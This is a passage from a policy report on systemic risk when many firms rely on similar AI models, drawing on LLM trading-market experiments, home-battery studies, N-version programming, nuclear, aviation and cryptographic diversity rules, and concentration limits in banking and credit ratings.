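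price = (average forecast for the next period + 3) / 1.05

The 3 is the asset's average dividend, and the 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5 per cent. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, which is also the value of the dividends. But if everyone forecasts 200, the price is about 193, so the forecasts appear nearly right. Participants know the dividend and the interest rate but not the formula or one another's forecasts. Saxena and colleagues counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300, five times the asset's value, for at least three periods.

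The researchers first filled each market with six copies of one model, and did this for 15 models. They then ran a market with six different models 50 times.

| Traders in the market | Runs | Runs with a bubble |
|---|---|---|
| Six copies of o3-mini, o3, OLMO-Think or Qwen3-14B | 6 to 20 for each model | 100% |
| Six copies of Qwen3-32B | 15 | 40% |
| Six copies of any of the ten other models | 6 to 20 for each model | 0% |
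| Six different models | 50 | 52% |
| Six people, in the 2008 experiment | 6 | 83% |

For all but one model, markets run entirely by that model were predictable, with a bubble either in every run or in none. The mixed market was unpredictable. It contained two models that always produced bubbles by themselves (Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think) and four that never did (R1-Llama, Gemma, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini). In 30 per cent of runs the price hardly moved. In 12 per cent, the market was fairly calm for 25 periods before most of the turbulence came. The researchers introduced no news or other shock, and only the random element in the models' answers differed between runs.

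Bubbles formed even though most of the models were stable by themselves, because some of the stable models changed their behaviour. Saxena and colleagues put one Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5 Mini into a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B, and every such market had a bubble. Both newcomers began by forecasting 60, then started to follow the trend when that lost them money. GPT-5 Mini did so cautiously, and bubbles took about nine periods to build, compared with six to seven when all six traders were Qwen. Gemini 3 Flash tried to predict what the others would forecast. It earned more than they did, and bubbles in its markets rose and collapsed faster than those in the all-Qwen market.

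These results count against treating variety as safe in itself. A rule that forced traders to adopt the six-model mixture would have raised the rate of bubbles from zero to about half in a market that used only Gemini 3 Flash, but cut it from 100 per cent to about half in one that used only Qwen3-14B. Even for a regulator who did not know which of the six models would come to dominate, the mixture would have been the worse choice for avoiding bubbles. Two of the six models always produced bubbles, so a uniform market with a randomly chosen model would have had one a third of the time, compared with about half the time for the mixed market.

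That comparison gives regulators only limited evidence, because the researchers tested just one mixture of six different models. Another mixture might have been more stable than its individual members. Some of the stable models may also have recognised the game. Gemini 3 Flash sometimes referred to the price formula, which nobody had given it, and GPT-5 Mini could identify the 2008 experiment when asked. A model that has learned the textbook answer of 60 might be less stable in an unfamiliar market.

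### How the market results fit together

The three experiments gave traders different sources of information, so their results are less contradictory than they appear. Hansen and Lee's traders had private signals, so their errors were partly independent. Ross and colleagues' traders shared one estimate of value, which made them collectively useful when the estimate was right and harmful when they all read the same reason to distrust it. In Saxena and colleagues' market, success depended on predicting other traders' forecasts, so a trader could profit by joining a rising trend.

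A regulator would therefore need to know not only whether firms share a model, but also whether they share data, whether each firm gains by following the others, and how the model behaves among traders unlike itself. The last of these complicates approving models one at a time. Gemini 3 Flash was the steadiest trader of the 15 when tested in a market of its own copies, but it made bubbles sharper in a market of Qwen traders.

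Only Saxena and colleagues put different models into the same market, so most of the evidence on how a diversity rule would affect prices comes from a single mixture of models. None of the three groups tested a market of different models fine-tuned from one base, which is the situation of the seven related banks.

These markets also lack the heavy borrowing and forced sales of August 2007. Hansen and Lee's traders each buy or sell one unit at a time, and Saxena and colleagues' participants only make forecasts and can't go bankrupt. Ross and colleagues limit their traders' cash and holdings, but none of the traders borrow. Adding debt would probably make bubbles and crashes worse, while limiting each trader's capital might stop a bubble before it reached five times the asset's value.

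Liquidity, meaning how easily traders can buy or sell without moving the price, is artificial as well. In Ross and colleagues' market, someone is always ready to trade at a fixed margin around the current price and cannot withdraw the way firms appear to have done in August 2007. Only Hansen and Lee's price simulation includes human traders, who make each type of decision at a fixed rate and never learn. In a real market, people might buy what the machines had oversold, or they might panic and sell too.

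Academic trading systems can also lack safeguards. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) tests controls that market rules require, and none of the systems it rated had any of them built in. The paper also feeds the measured decisions of language models into a simulated market to find how many similar agents it takes to cause a crash. The wider research on AI trading often leaves out trading costs. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 systems that researchers had tested in real, simulated or historical markets, and found that only 47 explicitly accounted for these costs. Without them, a simulated trader may trade far more often than a real one would.

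The models are also out of date. Hansen and Lee used four models from 2024 and early 2025. The other two groups used somewhat newer ones, but many were small, cheap versions, and none is among the most capable available in December 2026. It is unclear which way this biases the results. The trend Ross and colleagues found implies that current models would act more alike, while Claude 3.7's steadiness in the colour test suggests that newer models might share fewer crude errors. Given Gemini 3 Flash's success among the Qwen traders, a capable model may also make a market less stable when it profits from doing so.

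Project Logos, the simulation project that Breeden mentioned, could fill some of these gaps. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, runs it with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) says the project will compare portfolio managers based on language models with rule-based ones under the same controlled conditions. The aim is to find out what makes decisions more or less correlated, including how the AI managers respond to constraints over time. BIS's *Project Logos* poster adds that the project will examine behaviour under stress and test interventions. The planned outputs are a working prototype and a report, but BIS does not appear to have published any results. The project page, last updated on 4 June 2026, lists the work as ongoing.

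The most useful experiment for evaluating a diversity rule would simulate the same stressed market many times with one model, with several fine-tunes of that model, and with unrelated models of similar accuracy. BIS has not said whether Logos will make that comparison.

### Batteries that follow the same price

There appears to be no equivalent study of electricity in which language models or similar AI agents control the equipment. The closest research concerns home batteries and electric cars that use ordinary software to charge when power is cheap. If thousands of them respond to the same price, they may all start charging in the same hour of the night and overload the local transformer, which connects a neighbourhood to the wider grid.

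*The overlooked price feedback* (Hirth, 2026) is the best of these studies and also reviews the earlier work. Almost all of the 18 earlier simulations of home batteries found new peaks in demand. In one, the peak demand of 74 German homes rose from 105 to 263 kilowatts. But all 18 assumed that the price would stay the same however many batteries responded to it. In reality, heavy charging raises the price in the cheapest hour, which creates an incentive to charge some batteries at another time.

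Hirth simulated German households with 2025 data, first with fixed prices and then with prices that respond to charging. When half of the households had a battery, the batteries raised the local peak by 83 per cent under fixed prices but lowered it by 6 per cent under responsive prices. The result held in most of the variations Hirth tried, including different years and different assumptions about how prices respond.

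A companion paper, *An analytical model to explain under which conditions home batteries create new load peaks* (Hirth, 2026), explains the difference with a little algebra. If prices are fixed, every battery charges at full power in the cheapest hour:

new peak = other demand in that hour + number of batteries × power of each

Fifty batteries of 4 kilowatts therefore add 200 kilowatts. If prices respond, batteries across the country fill the overnight dip in demand (after subtracting wind and solar power) much as water fills a valley, until the price is level. When the dip is V-shaped, the formula becomes

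new peak = other demand at the lowest point of the dip + s√(rE)

where E is the energy that all the country's flexible equipment takes in overnight, s is the neighbourhood's share of it, and r is how steeply the sides of the dip rise. The power of each battery no longer matters, because few of them charge at full power. If the 50 batteries hold 8 kilowatt-hours each and the dip spreads their charging over the equivalent of eight hours, they add only about 50 kilowatts.

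Under the formula, extra demand could still cause trouble where batteries are concentrated. If the number of batteries doubles everywhere, s stays the same and E doubles, so extra local demand rises by only about 41 per cent. If it doubles in one wealthy suburb, s doubles there while E barely changes, so the suburb's extra demand nearly doubles. Hirth suggests that network companies may need to limit battery charging or raise network charges in such places.

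Price feedback has opposite effects in the markets for shares and overnight electricity. When the power price rises, batteries delay charging, which spreads out their demand. In Saxena and colleagues' market, a rising price led the traders to forecast a higher one, which made them act more alike. The same degree of similarity can therefore be harmless in one sector and dangerous in another, and a single limit on error correlation for all critical sectors would not account for this difference.

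The reassuring result depends on electricity suppliers predicting how batteries will respond and building that into the prices they bid before the day begins. Hirth points out that this is difficult when the batteries are identical. If several hours cost the same, the price doesn't determine which one a battery will choose. If one hour is slightly cheaper, the batteries may all move to it, and once suppliers adjust, they may all move again. Some diversity in how batteries behave therefore helps, because it makes their response more predictable.

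Field evidence shows that batteries can end up charging at the same time when prices do not respond to demand. Hirth's review includes a British trial with 708 battery installations in low-income homes, on a tariff that was cheapest from 2 a.m. to 5 a.m. The homes' average demand shifted to a peak at 2 a.m., about 40 per cent above the evening peak before the batteries were installed. The cheap hours were set in advance, so the extra demand at 2 a.m. did not raise the price. An electricity company could reduce such a peak without changing the batteries' software by giving different homes different cheap hours, much as Germany varied the cut-offs of its older solar inverters.

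None of this work addresses the risk of several grid operators using the same AI forecast. If the forecast misjudged demand, the operators would all share the error, and prices based on the forecast would not correct it until the real demand arrived. Researchers could test this without AI trading agents by replaying past cold evenings for three neighbouring operators, first with one shared forecasting model and then with a different model for each, and counting how often all three ran short of power together.

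## Required diversity in nuclear plants, aircraft and cryptography

Designers of nuclear reactors, aircraft and encryption have deliberately used diversity for decades, mostly in ordinary software. One of their main methods is N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a program from the same specification. The programs run in parallel and a majority vote decides the output. If each of three programs fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, the vote fails on about three inputs in a million. Early advocates largely assumed that separate teams would produce independent failures.

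### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities, working alone, each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program reads simulated radar points, checks 15 geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 finished programs on a million new inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

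Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Sending the work to different universities did not prevent shared failures. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from California failed on all of them.

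The students had made the same mistakes in geometry. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle they form, which should be either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and tests may catch one-off slips more easily, so the faults that remain tend to be shared. If so, careful testing improves each program but makes the remaining errors more alike.

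Most of the programmers had less than a year of experience outside their degree courses, and the task was small. But the most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made several of the common mistakes.

Voting still helped. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that groups of three programs from the experiment were, on average, about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some groups were less reliable than some single programs.

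### Why separate teams fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already explained how this could happen. Let θ be the difficulty of an input, meaning the chance that a randomly chosen team's program fails on it. For two teams that work entirely independently,

chance that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the probability that both programs fail if their failures are independent. The second is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard, 30 per cent of programs fail on each hard input, and no program fails on the rest. A single program then fails 0.3 per cent of the time. Two programs fail together 0.09 per cent of the time, 100 times as often as independence predicts. The second program prevents 70 per cent of the first one's failures, which is useful but far less than the 99.7 per cent expected under independence. Hard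 applications caused shared errors in the same way in the earlier example of two loan tools.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, replied that teams can do better if they use deliberately different methods. An input that is hard for one method may be easy for another. With methods A and B, the formula becomes

chance that both fail = (average of θ for A) × (average of θ for B) + covariance of the two difficulties

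The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Suppose each method has its own 1 per cent of hard inputs. If half of A's hard inputs are also hard for B, the two programs fail together 0.045 per cent of the time, half as often as before. If none are, the programs never fail together, which is better than if they failed independently. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project.

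Using a different method can also make joint failures more likely if that method is poor. If 40 per cent of method B's programs failed on the inputs that are hard for method A, a pair with one program from each method would fail together at least 0.12 per cent of the time, more often than two programs written with method A.

The benefit also depends on how the system combines its programs. If any one program can trigger the action, as when either of two computers can shut down a reactor, adding a program cannot increase the chance that the system fails to act. A majority vote, however, can be wrong more often than a single program. On an input that 60 per cent of programs get wrong, a vote of three independently written programs is wrong 65 per cent of the time.

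### The same experiment with AI programmers

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports a repeat of the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of students. The researchers combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages to make 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 tests. This was closer to the forced variety that Littlewood and Miller had recommended, but the programs still did not fail independently. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

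Changing the tool made only a modest difference. Ron and colleagues compared every pair of programs in which both had failed at least once. Of the pairs written by the same tool, 65 per cent failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55 per cent of the pairs written by different tools. The main cause of these shared failures was again geometry. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

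Voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 per program to 131 per group of three. The published totals are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs making the circle mistake and failing on the same 419 inputs. In a group of three, two of those programs would outvote a correct third, and this accounts for almost all the failures that remained after voting.

Three programs written with OpenAI's Codex would have done better than the average mixed group, because none of the 11 accepted Codex programs ever failed. A buyer could not have learned this from the acceptance test, because all 48 programs had passed it. The experiment covered one small task, with one program for each combination of tool, model and language, and newer models have since replaced many of those it used.

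### What nuclear regulators require

Nuclear regulators relied on diversity before reactors used software. US design criteria require two independent systems for controlling the nuclear reaction. The two must work on different principles, and one must use control rods. Canada required two independent and diverse shutdown systems. A National Academies report quotes a 1996 draft guide in which the Canadian regulator warned that using software in both systems could compromise their diversity.

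The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted its policy on digital safety systems in 1993. If a plant has four redundant computers that can each trigger a shutdown, and all run the same software, a hidden error could disable all four when the plant needs them. The policy required the operator to assume, without having to estimate the likelihood, that such a common failure happened during each accident in the plant's safety analysis, and to work out whether the plant would still be safe. If the failure could disable a safety function, the operator had to provide a diverse means of protection and document why the same fault was unlikely to affect it. The control room also needed independent displays and manual controls for the most critical functions.

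The diverse means could be simpler than the main system. It could perform a different function that also kept the plant safe, or use equipment below the highest safety grade if that equipment was reliable enough. It could also be a person pressing a button, if there was enough time.

*Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (Preckshot, 1994), a manual written for the NRC, distinguishes six kinds of diversity. The last column gives a possible counterpart for a bank's AI tools.

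| Kind | What differs in a reactor | Possible counterpart in a bank |
|---|---|---|
| Human | The people who design or maintain each system | Separate teams that fine-tune and test each tool |
| Design | The approach to the problem | A language model and a simple statistical score |
| Software | Programs written by separate teams | Models with separate base models |
| Functional | The physical action taken | A loan-scoring tool and a fixed limit on total lending |
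| Signal | The measurements that trigger action | Separate sources of data about borrowers |
| Equipment | The hardware | Separate chips and data centres |

Preckshot warns that buying from different manufacturers does not guarantee diversity, because their computers may contain the same chips. Two suppliers may also sell the same circuit board under different labels. He cites Knight and Leveson's finding as evidence of a weakness in relying on separate programming teams.

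No accepted scale exists for measuring how much diversity is enough. A study for the NRC proposed a numerical method in 2010, but the NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024) cautions reviewers that nobody has benchmarked the method and that an applicant should not rely on it alone. Reviewers instead judge each design, with more scrutiny for systems whose failure would matter more. A reactor's shutdown system needs a detailed assessment, while a cooling unit for the control room needs a less rigorous one.

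### Why the NRC relaxed its policy

The nuclear industry had long objected to diversity as the only accepted remedy. According to NRC slides on the policy's history, the agency reaffirmed the policy in 2009 after the industry proposed using risk analysis to avoid installing diverse backup systems. Campbell (2022) made the industry's case again in *Digital Instrumentation and Control Common Cause Failure Policy Considerations*, on behalf of the Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents plant operators and suppliers.

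Campbell argued that the 1993 policy reflected a lack of experience and standards that the industry had since overcome. The extra equipment, engineering and maintenance made digital upgrades so expensive and complex that plants kept obsolete analogue systems. This could reduce safety, since digital equipment had performed well where plants had installed it. After upgrading its turbine and feedwater controls, one utility reported 74 to 95 per cent fewer emergency shutdowns linked to those systems. These were not safety systems, and the figures come from an organisation with a financial interest in the outcome.

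Campbell's most general objection was that diversity does little about mistakes in the requirements. If engineers specify the wrong behaviour and give that specification to two teams, both teams will build the mistake into their systems, and both systems will pass tests based on the specification. Two banks with unrelated models would have the same problem if both told the models to ignore a type of debt that turned out to matter.

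NRC staff recommended a change that August. In *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, Dorman (2022) wrote that more mature digital design, better guidance on using risk in decisions and better controls on the quality of risk models had created the opportunity for it. Dorman also wrote that plants had used the existing policy successfully, and the staff did not conclude that diversity had failed.

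The commissioners approved the new policy in May 2023, and *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Veil, 2023) gave staff its text. An operator can now show that other measures adequately prevent or limit a common failure, or that the failure would add little to the plant's overall risk. Otherwise, the plant still needs a diverse means of protection. The commissioners went further than their staff on independent manual controls. Dorman had considered it impractical to apply risk analysis to that requirement, but the final policy lets operators propose an alternative if the plant would be equally safe.

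Dorman also limited the use of risk analysis. The NRC did not have enough experience to estimate the probability of a digital common-cause failure with confidence, so for the most important systems, staff would not accept an argument that good design had made such a failure improbable. They expected operators to assume a deliberately high probability and calculate how much the failure would raise the risk of damage to the reactor core. Financial supervisors know even less about how often AI models will fail together, so they should give little weight to a bank's own estimate that a common failure is unlikely.

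### Airbus and Boeing

Aircraft designers face a stricter target. Regulators want catastrophic failures of a flight control system to be so rare that nobody expects one in the life of an aircraft type. Engineers usually interpret this as one failure in a billion flying hours. Testing cannot show in advance that a system meets this target. By the statistical rule that Littlewood and colleagues use, 99 per cent confidence would require about 4.6 billion hours of testing without a failure, or more than 500,000 years. Eckhardt and Lee's result means that engineers also cannot show it by multiplying the failure rates of two separately written programs, even though the product would be small enough.

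Airbus adopted software diversity anyway. On the A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, the movable surfaces that give a wing more lift at low speed. Knight and Leveson explain that if the programs' outputs differed by too much for too long, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures. Airbus later used separately written software on the A320, A330 and A340. According to Littlewood and colleagues, the certification of these later aircraft did not depend on the diversity, which served only as an additional reason for confidence.

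Boeing decided against separately written software for the 777 because it would have had to restrict communication between software engineers and system engineers, which it valued as a way to catch mistakes in the requirements. Both manufacturers did use different types of processor in their redundant computers. The choice about software depended partly on which errors each company feared more. A similar conflict could arise with AI, because vendors that share what they learn about a dangerous flaw will fix it faster, but their models may also become more alike.

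The 1992 certification guidelines that Littlewood and colleagues describe let manufacturers choose whether to use dissimilar software. A manufacturer could offer diversity as an alternative to some of the standard checks, but it had to demonstrate the specific benefit it claimed. A regulator could treat AI models the same way and give credit for a bank's second model only after seeing the two models fail on different cases.

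Little operating evidence exists to settle the disagreement. By 2001 nobody had reported a catastrophic failure caused by a software design fault in the diverse systems that Littlewood and colleagues reviewed. The programs had sometimes produced different results, but a brief hardware fault could cause this as well as a software error. The public data did not show whether manufacturers would have gained more safety by spending the same money on one better program.

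### Backup algorithms in cryptography

Cryptographers use diversity to prepare for unpredictable discoveries. Future quantum computers could break much of the encryption now in use, so NIST, the US standards agency, has chosen replacements. Its main method for agreeing on secret keys, ML-KEM, relies on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In March 2025 NIST chose a backup, HQC, which relies on the mathematics of error-correcting codes. For digital signatures, SecurityWeek describes SPHINCS+ as a backup for two lattice-based methods, Dilithium (now called ML-DSA) and FALCON.

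Under this policy, NIST recommends ML-KEM to everyone as the first choice and keeps different algorithms as backups, rather than spreading users across several algorithms. Having a single first choice makes it easier for computers to communicate and lets experts focus their scrutiny on one design.

Two lattice results that AI systems found in 2026 test this policy. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK, a lattice-based candidate for a US signature standard. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys, although the design had survived two years of expert review. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and its designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). The attack did not break ML-KEM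 or ML-DSA, which are also lattice-based but don't rely on the same lattice problem as HAWK, so the weakness did not extend to these two schemes from the same mathematical family.

The November result came closer to the danger NIST had planned for. Anthropic published four papers of results from an internal Claude model, as The Record (2026) reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. Three support the security of some lattice systems. The fourth describes a new attack, a fast quantum algorithm for certain problems about structured lattices, whose repeating pattern makes encryption more efficient. ML-KEM and ML-DSA also use structured lattices. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026), found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the attack does not break either standard, but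 expected it to improve. In its *Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* (2026), NIST said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. An improved attack that broke structured lattices more generally could defeat the main methods for both encryption and signatures at once. HQC and SPHINCS+ would then be valuable because the attack would not apply to them directly.

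But a backup has to be ready before the main system fails. NIST finalised ML-KEM in 2024, but when it chose HQC as the backup, it planned to have only a draft standard about a year later. If an attack broke ML-KEM without warning, probably few organisations could switch quickly. Switching also would not protect messages that an attacker had already recorded. To protect those, an organisation would have had to encrypt them with both methods from the start, so that an attacker had to break both.

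AI could also weaken the protection that comes from using algorithms based on different mathematics. If AI systems become much better at finding attacks of every kind, two unrelated algorithms could be broken within months of each other, even if no single discovery breaks both.

### What carries over to AI models

These precedents support requiring a backup within each organisation more than variety across a sector. An NRC reviewer asks whether one plant can survive a common failure, and two neighbouring plants may install the same main system and the same backup. Every aircraft of one type can carry the same set of different programs. The German rule that spread out the cut-off points of solar inverters is a closer precedent for requiring organisations to differ from one another.

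The distinction matters less for reactors than for banks. A software fault shared by two reactors causes trouble at both only if both meet the conditions that trigger it, whereas ten banks using the same main and backup models can all receive the same bad news within a second.

Regulators could adopt the NRC's practice of assuming a common failure more easily than a limit on error correlation. A supervisor could tell each bank to assume that its main model and every related model it uses give wrong answers for a day without warning. The bank would have to show how it would notice, what it would use instead and how quickly it could switch. The backup might be a simple score and a group of loan officers instead of a second large model. The officers' capacity would need testing, since they may not be able to review 10,000 applications in time.

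Engineers also have a precise specification, which AI users often lack. Knight and Leveson could check every output against a reference program. Nobody can say with the same certainty whether a bank should have sold a bond or refused a loan, so when two models disagree, it may be unclear which one is wrong. There may also be no safe response to a disagreement. When two programs that controlled Swedish railway signals disagreed, the system turned the signals red. A bank can usually delay a loan, but a grid operator with two conflicting demand forecasts still has to schedule power plants for the evening.

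Such reviews would be harder to sustain for AI. The NRC examines a limited number of plants whose safety software rarely changes, while a banking supervisor might have to review thousands of firms whose vendors replace models several times a year. The supervisor could limit its reviews to the largest firms and the most critical uses.

A bank should choose its second model by running candidates on the cases that its main model gets wrong. In the experiment with AI programmers, programs written by different companies' tools passed the same 200 tests and then failed on exactly the same inputs. More ordinary tests might also have missed the problem, but a test designer who knew that circles and angles were difficult could have found it with a few well-chosen triangles.

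## Legal limits on concentration in banking, credit ratings and telecoms

The rules for reactors and aircraft require differences within a single plant or machine. Regulators of banks, credit ratings, auditors and mobile networks have had to decide how much should depend on any one company, which is closer to the problem of the ten banks. They have tried numerical limits, duties to consider alternatives and direct supervision of suppliers, with very different results.

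### The limit on a bank's largest exposures

A bank that lends too much to one customer can fail when that customer does. Ordinary capital rules do little about this because, as FSB's *Consolidated Basel Framework* (2019) explains, they implicitly assume that a bank spreads its money over infinitely many small loans. The Basel Committee, where banking supervisors from many countries agree on common standards, therefore added a separate limit as a backstop.

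The limit applies to exposure, roughly the amount a bank would lose if a borrower or trading partner paid nothing back. BIS's *Large exposures standard* caps a bank's exposure to one counterparty at 25 per cent of its Tier 1 capital, the core funds that absorb losses first. The cap is 15 per cent between two of the world's most systemically important banks. A bank that breaches either limit must tell its supervisor immediately and correct the breach quickly. National supervisors enforce the standard and may set stricter limits.

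For a bank with €10 billion of core capital, the general limit is €2.5 billion. If its largest borrower fails and repays nothing, the bank still has €7.5 billion of that capital. The lower limit between the largest banks also protects the system. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for measuring and controlling large exposures* points out that limits on exposures between banks can directly reduce contagion.

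A bank cannot avoid the limit by lending to five subsidiaries of one company, because it must add up its exposures to connected counterparties, which the Committee describes as interdependent and likely to fail together. Companies can be connected through ownership or because one depends heavily on another for its income. A regulator could similarly count the seven tools with a common base model as one exposure, but it would need records of which model each tool was built on that are as reliable as the ownership records banks use.

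The limit exempts lending to governments, as earlier European rules largely did. In 2012 Greek banks lost more than their entire core capital when their government restructured its debt. Firms could press for similar exemptions from a limit on AI models, and they would lobby hardest to exempt the model they found most difficult to replace.

The limit also applies to each bank separately. The investment firm Archegos used several banks to make large bets on the same few shares, and no bank could see the full extent of Archegos's dealings with the others. When Archegos collapsed in March 2021, its banks lost more than $10 billion, about $5.5 billion of it at Credit Suisse. A limit on each bank's use of any one AI model would have the same gap, because all the banks could choose the same few models.

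### What would be the unit for a model?

The banking limit works largely because banks can express a loan, a bond and a derivative in the same unit, the money they might lose, and an examiner can check the total against their accounts. Dependence on an AI model has no equally natural unit. The contract price is a poor measure because a bank can download an open-weight model for free. The number of queries is also a poor measure because a million answers to customers may matter less than one instruction to sell bonds.

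The closest equivalent would be the money a bank could lose before it noticed a flaw and stopped using the model:

exposure = value of decisions per day × days until the bank notices × share of that value lost

Suppose the bank with €10 billion of core capital uses a model to approve €40 million of loans a day. If the bank took 60 days to notice a flaw and lost 5 per cent of the money lent in that time, its exposure would be €120 million, or 1.2 per cent of its capital. If it took 360 days and lost 20 per cent, the exposure would be €2.88 billion, or 28.8 per cent. Reasonable analysts could therefore disagree about whether the exposure from the same model is about a twentieth of the 25 per cent limit or above it.

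A regulator could settle the dispute by prescribing the assumptions. Banking rules similarly give banks a standard formula for derivatives, whose future value nobody knows. If every bank had to assume 90 days and a 10 per cent loss, the exposure in this example would be €360 million. These assumptions would be partly arbitrary, but supervisors could compare results across banks.

Even then, the formula would work only for a hidden flaw in one bank's decisions. In an outage, the bank loses business until it switches, so recovery time matters more than detection time. When several banks react the same way, each bank's loss depends on how many others sell at the same moment, which no bank can calculate from its own records. Supervisors would also have to agree on which systems to include. The Financial Stability Board found that some authorities use the definition of AI from the OECD or the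 EU's AI Act, others have their own and a few have none.

### Credit ratings and the duty to consider a small agency

Credit rating agencies are the closest parallel to shared AI models. They publish opinions on how likely companies and governments are to repay their debts. Three agencies, S&P, Moody's and Fitch, dominate the market, and thousands of investors rely on the same few opinions. If a large agency misjudges a type of bond, many investors can make the same mistake.

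The EU changed its rules in 2013 to encourage competition and reduce this reliance. *The market for small credit rating agencies in the EU* (2021), by the European Securities and Markets Authority, describes the main provisions. Structured products, which package many loans into securities, must have ratings from at least two agencies. Any issuer (a company or public body that sells debt) that plans to appoint two or more agencies must consider one with no more than 10 per cent of the EU market, and must record the decision if it does not appoint one. Issuers of some repackaged structured products must also rotate agencies.

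The two-agency rule ensures that ratings come from more than one supplier, but the agencies may still judge risk in the same way. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many American mortgage securities had top ratings from two or more agencies, which relied on similar assumptions about house prices. When those assumptions proved wrong, the second rating gave investors little protection.

The duty to consider a small agency has had little visible effect. Keogh reported in the Financial Mirror that Moody's and S&P together had more than 70 per cent of the market by revenue in 2012, before the new rules, and Fitch had almost 18 per cent. ESMA's later figures for the three agencies combined come from the 2021 study and its annual reports, including the *CRA Market Share Report* for 2024 and 2025.

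| ESMA's figures for | Share of the three largest agencies |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 92% |
| 2018 | 93% |
| 2020 | 91% |
| 2023 | 90.3% |
| 2024 | 90.3% |
| 2025 | 91.9% |

In the latest edition, based on 2024 revenue, S&P alone has just over half the market. The share held by Scope, a European challenger, fell from 1.8 to 1.2 per cent in a year. There is no sign in these figures that concentration fell, though they are not evidence of what would have happened without the rules.

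The 2021 study found that of 31,518 bonds and other instruments with two or more ratings, 30,948, or 98 per cent, had no rating from a small agency. Issuers could comply by recording that they had considered one. ESMA supervises the agencies, but national authorities enforce this duty because it falls on issuers. To check the records, the authorities would have had to contact 4,169 issuers, and a document cannot prove that an issuer seriously considered a small agency.

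Issuers mostly used small agencies in local markets where one rating was enough, while those that wanted several ratings went to the large agencies. A duty to consider small agencies could not solve this problem. A bank may likewise choose the popular AI model if its auditors, staff and software suppliers already know it.

ESMA simulated how two stronger rules would affect concentration in 140 local markets, measured by the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which runs from near 0 to 10,000. Competition authorities generally consider a market above 2,500 highly concentrated. The actual average was 3,707 in mid-2021. If the rules had required every issuer with two or more ratings to use a small agency, the average would have been 2,231. If they had also required every issuer to have at least two ratings, it would have been 1,586.

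Much of that fall follows from the assumptions. In the simulation, issuers replaced one large agency with a small one, and the small agencies could take on the work without first hiring staff or building systems. ESMA acknowledges that a more realistic version would allow time for this. The simulation measured market shares, not the accuracy of the ratings. Becker and Milbourn found in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011) that as Fitch gained market share in the United States, its two rivals' ratings became more generous and predicted defaults less well. Issuers pay for their ratings and may prefer a lenient agency. A bank would have less reason to want a lenient model for its own loans, but it might want one for calculating how much capital it must hold.

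The choice of unit also affects which agencies count as small. Scope is tiny by revenue, but in September 2025 it had rated 33 per cent of the non-financial corporate instruments that ESMA counted, more than Fitch's 24 per cent. That count includes ratings that no issuer had requested. A regulator of AI models would face a similar choice between measuring a developer's revenue and measuring the number of decisions its models influence. An open-weight developer could rank near the bottom by revenue but near the top by decisions influenced.

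The combined share of the three agencies does not show how the market is divided among them. In Britain their combined share was 91.6 per cent in 2024, according to the FCA's *Credit Rating Agency UK market share report for 2024*, about the same as in the EU. But S&P had only 35 per cent, with Moody's and Fitch at about 28 per cent each. A serious error by S&P alone would therefore affect less of the British market than of the EU market.

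### Audit reforms that Britain did not adopt

The British government considered similar binding rules for company auditors. Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, known as the Big Four, audited 97 per cent of the country's largest listed companies when the Competition and Markets Authority studied the market. If one of the four collapsed, as Arthur Andersen had in 2002, many companies would have to find a new auditor among the remaining three, some of which might be ineligible because they already sold them other services.

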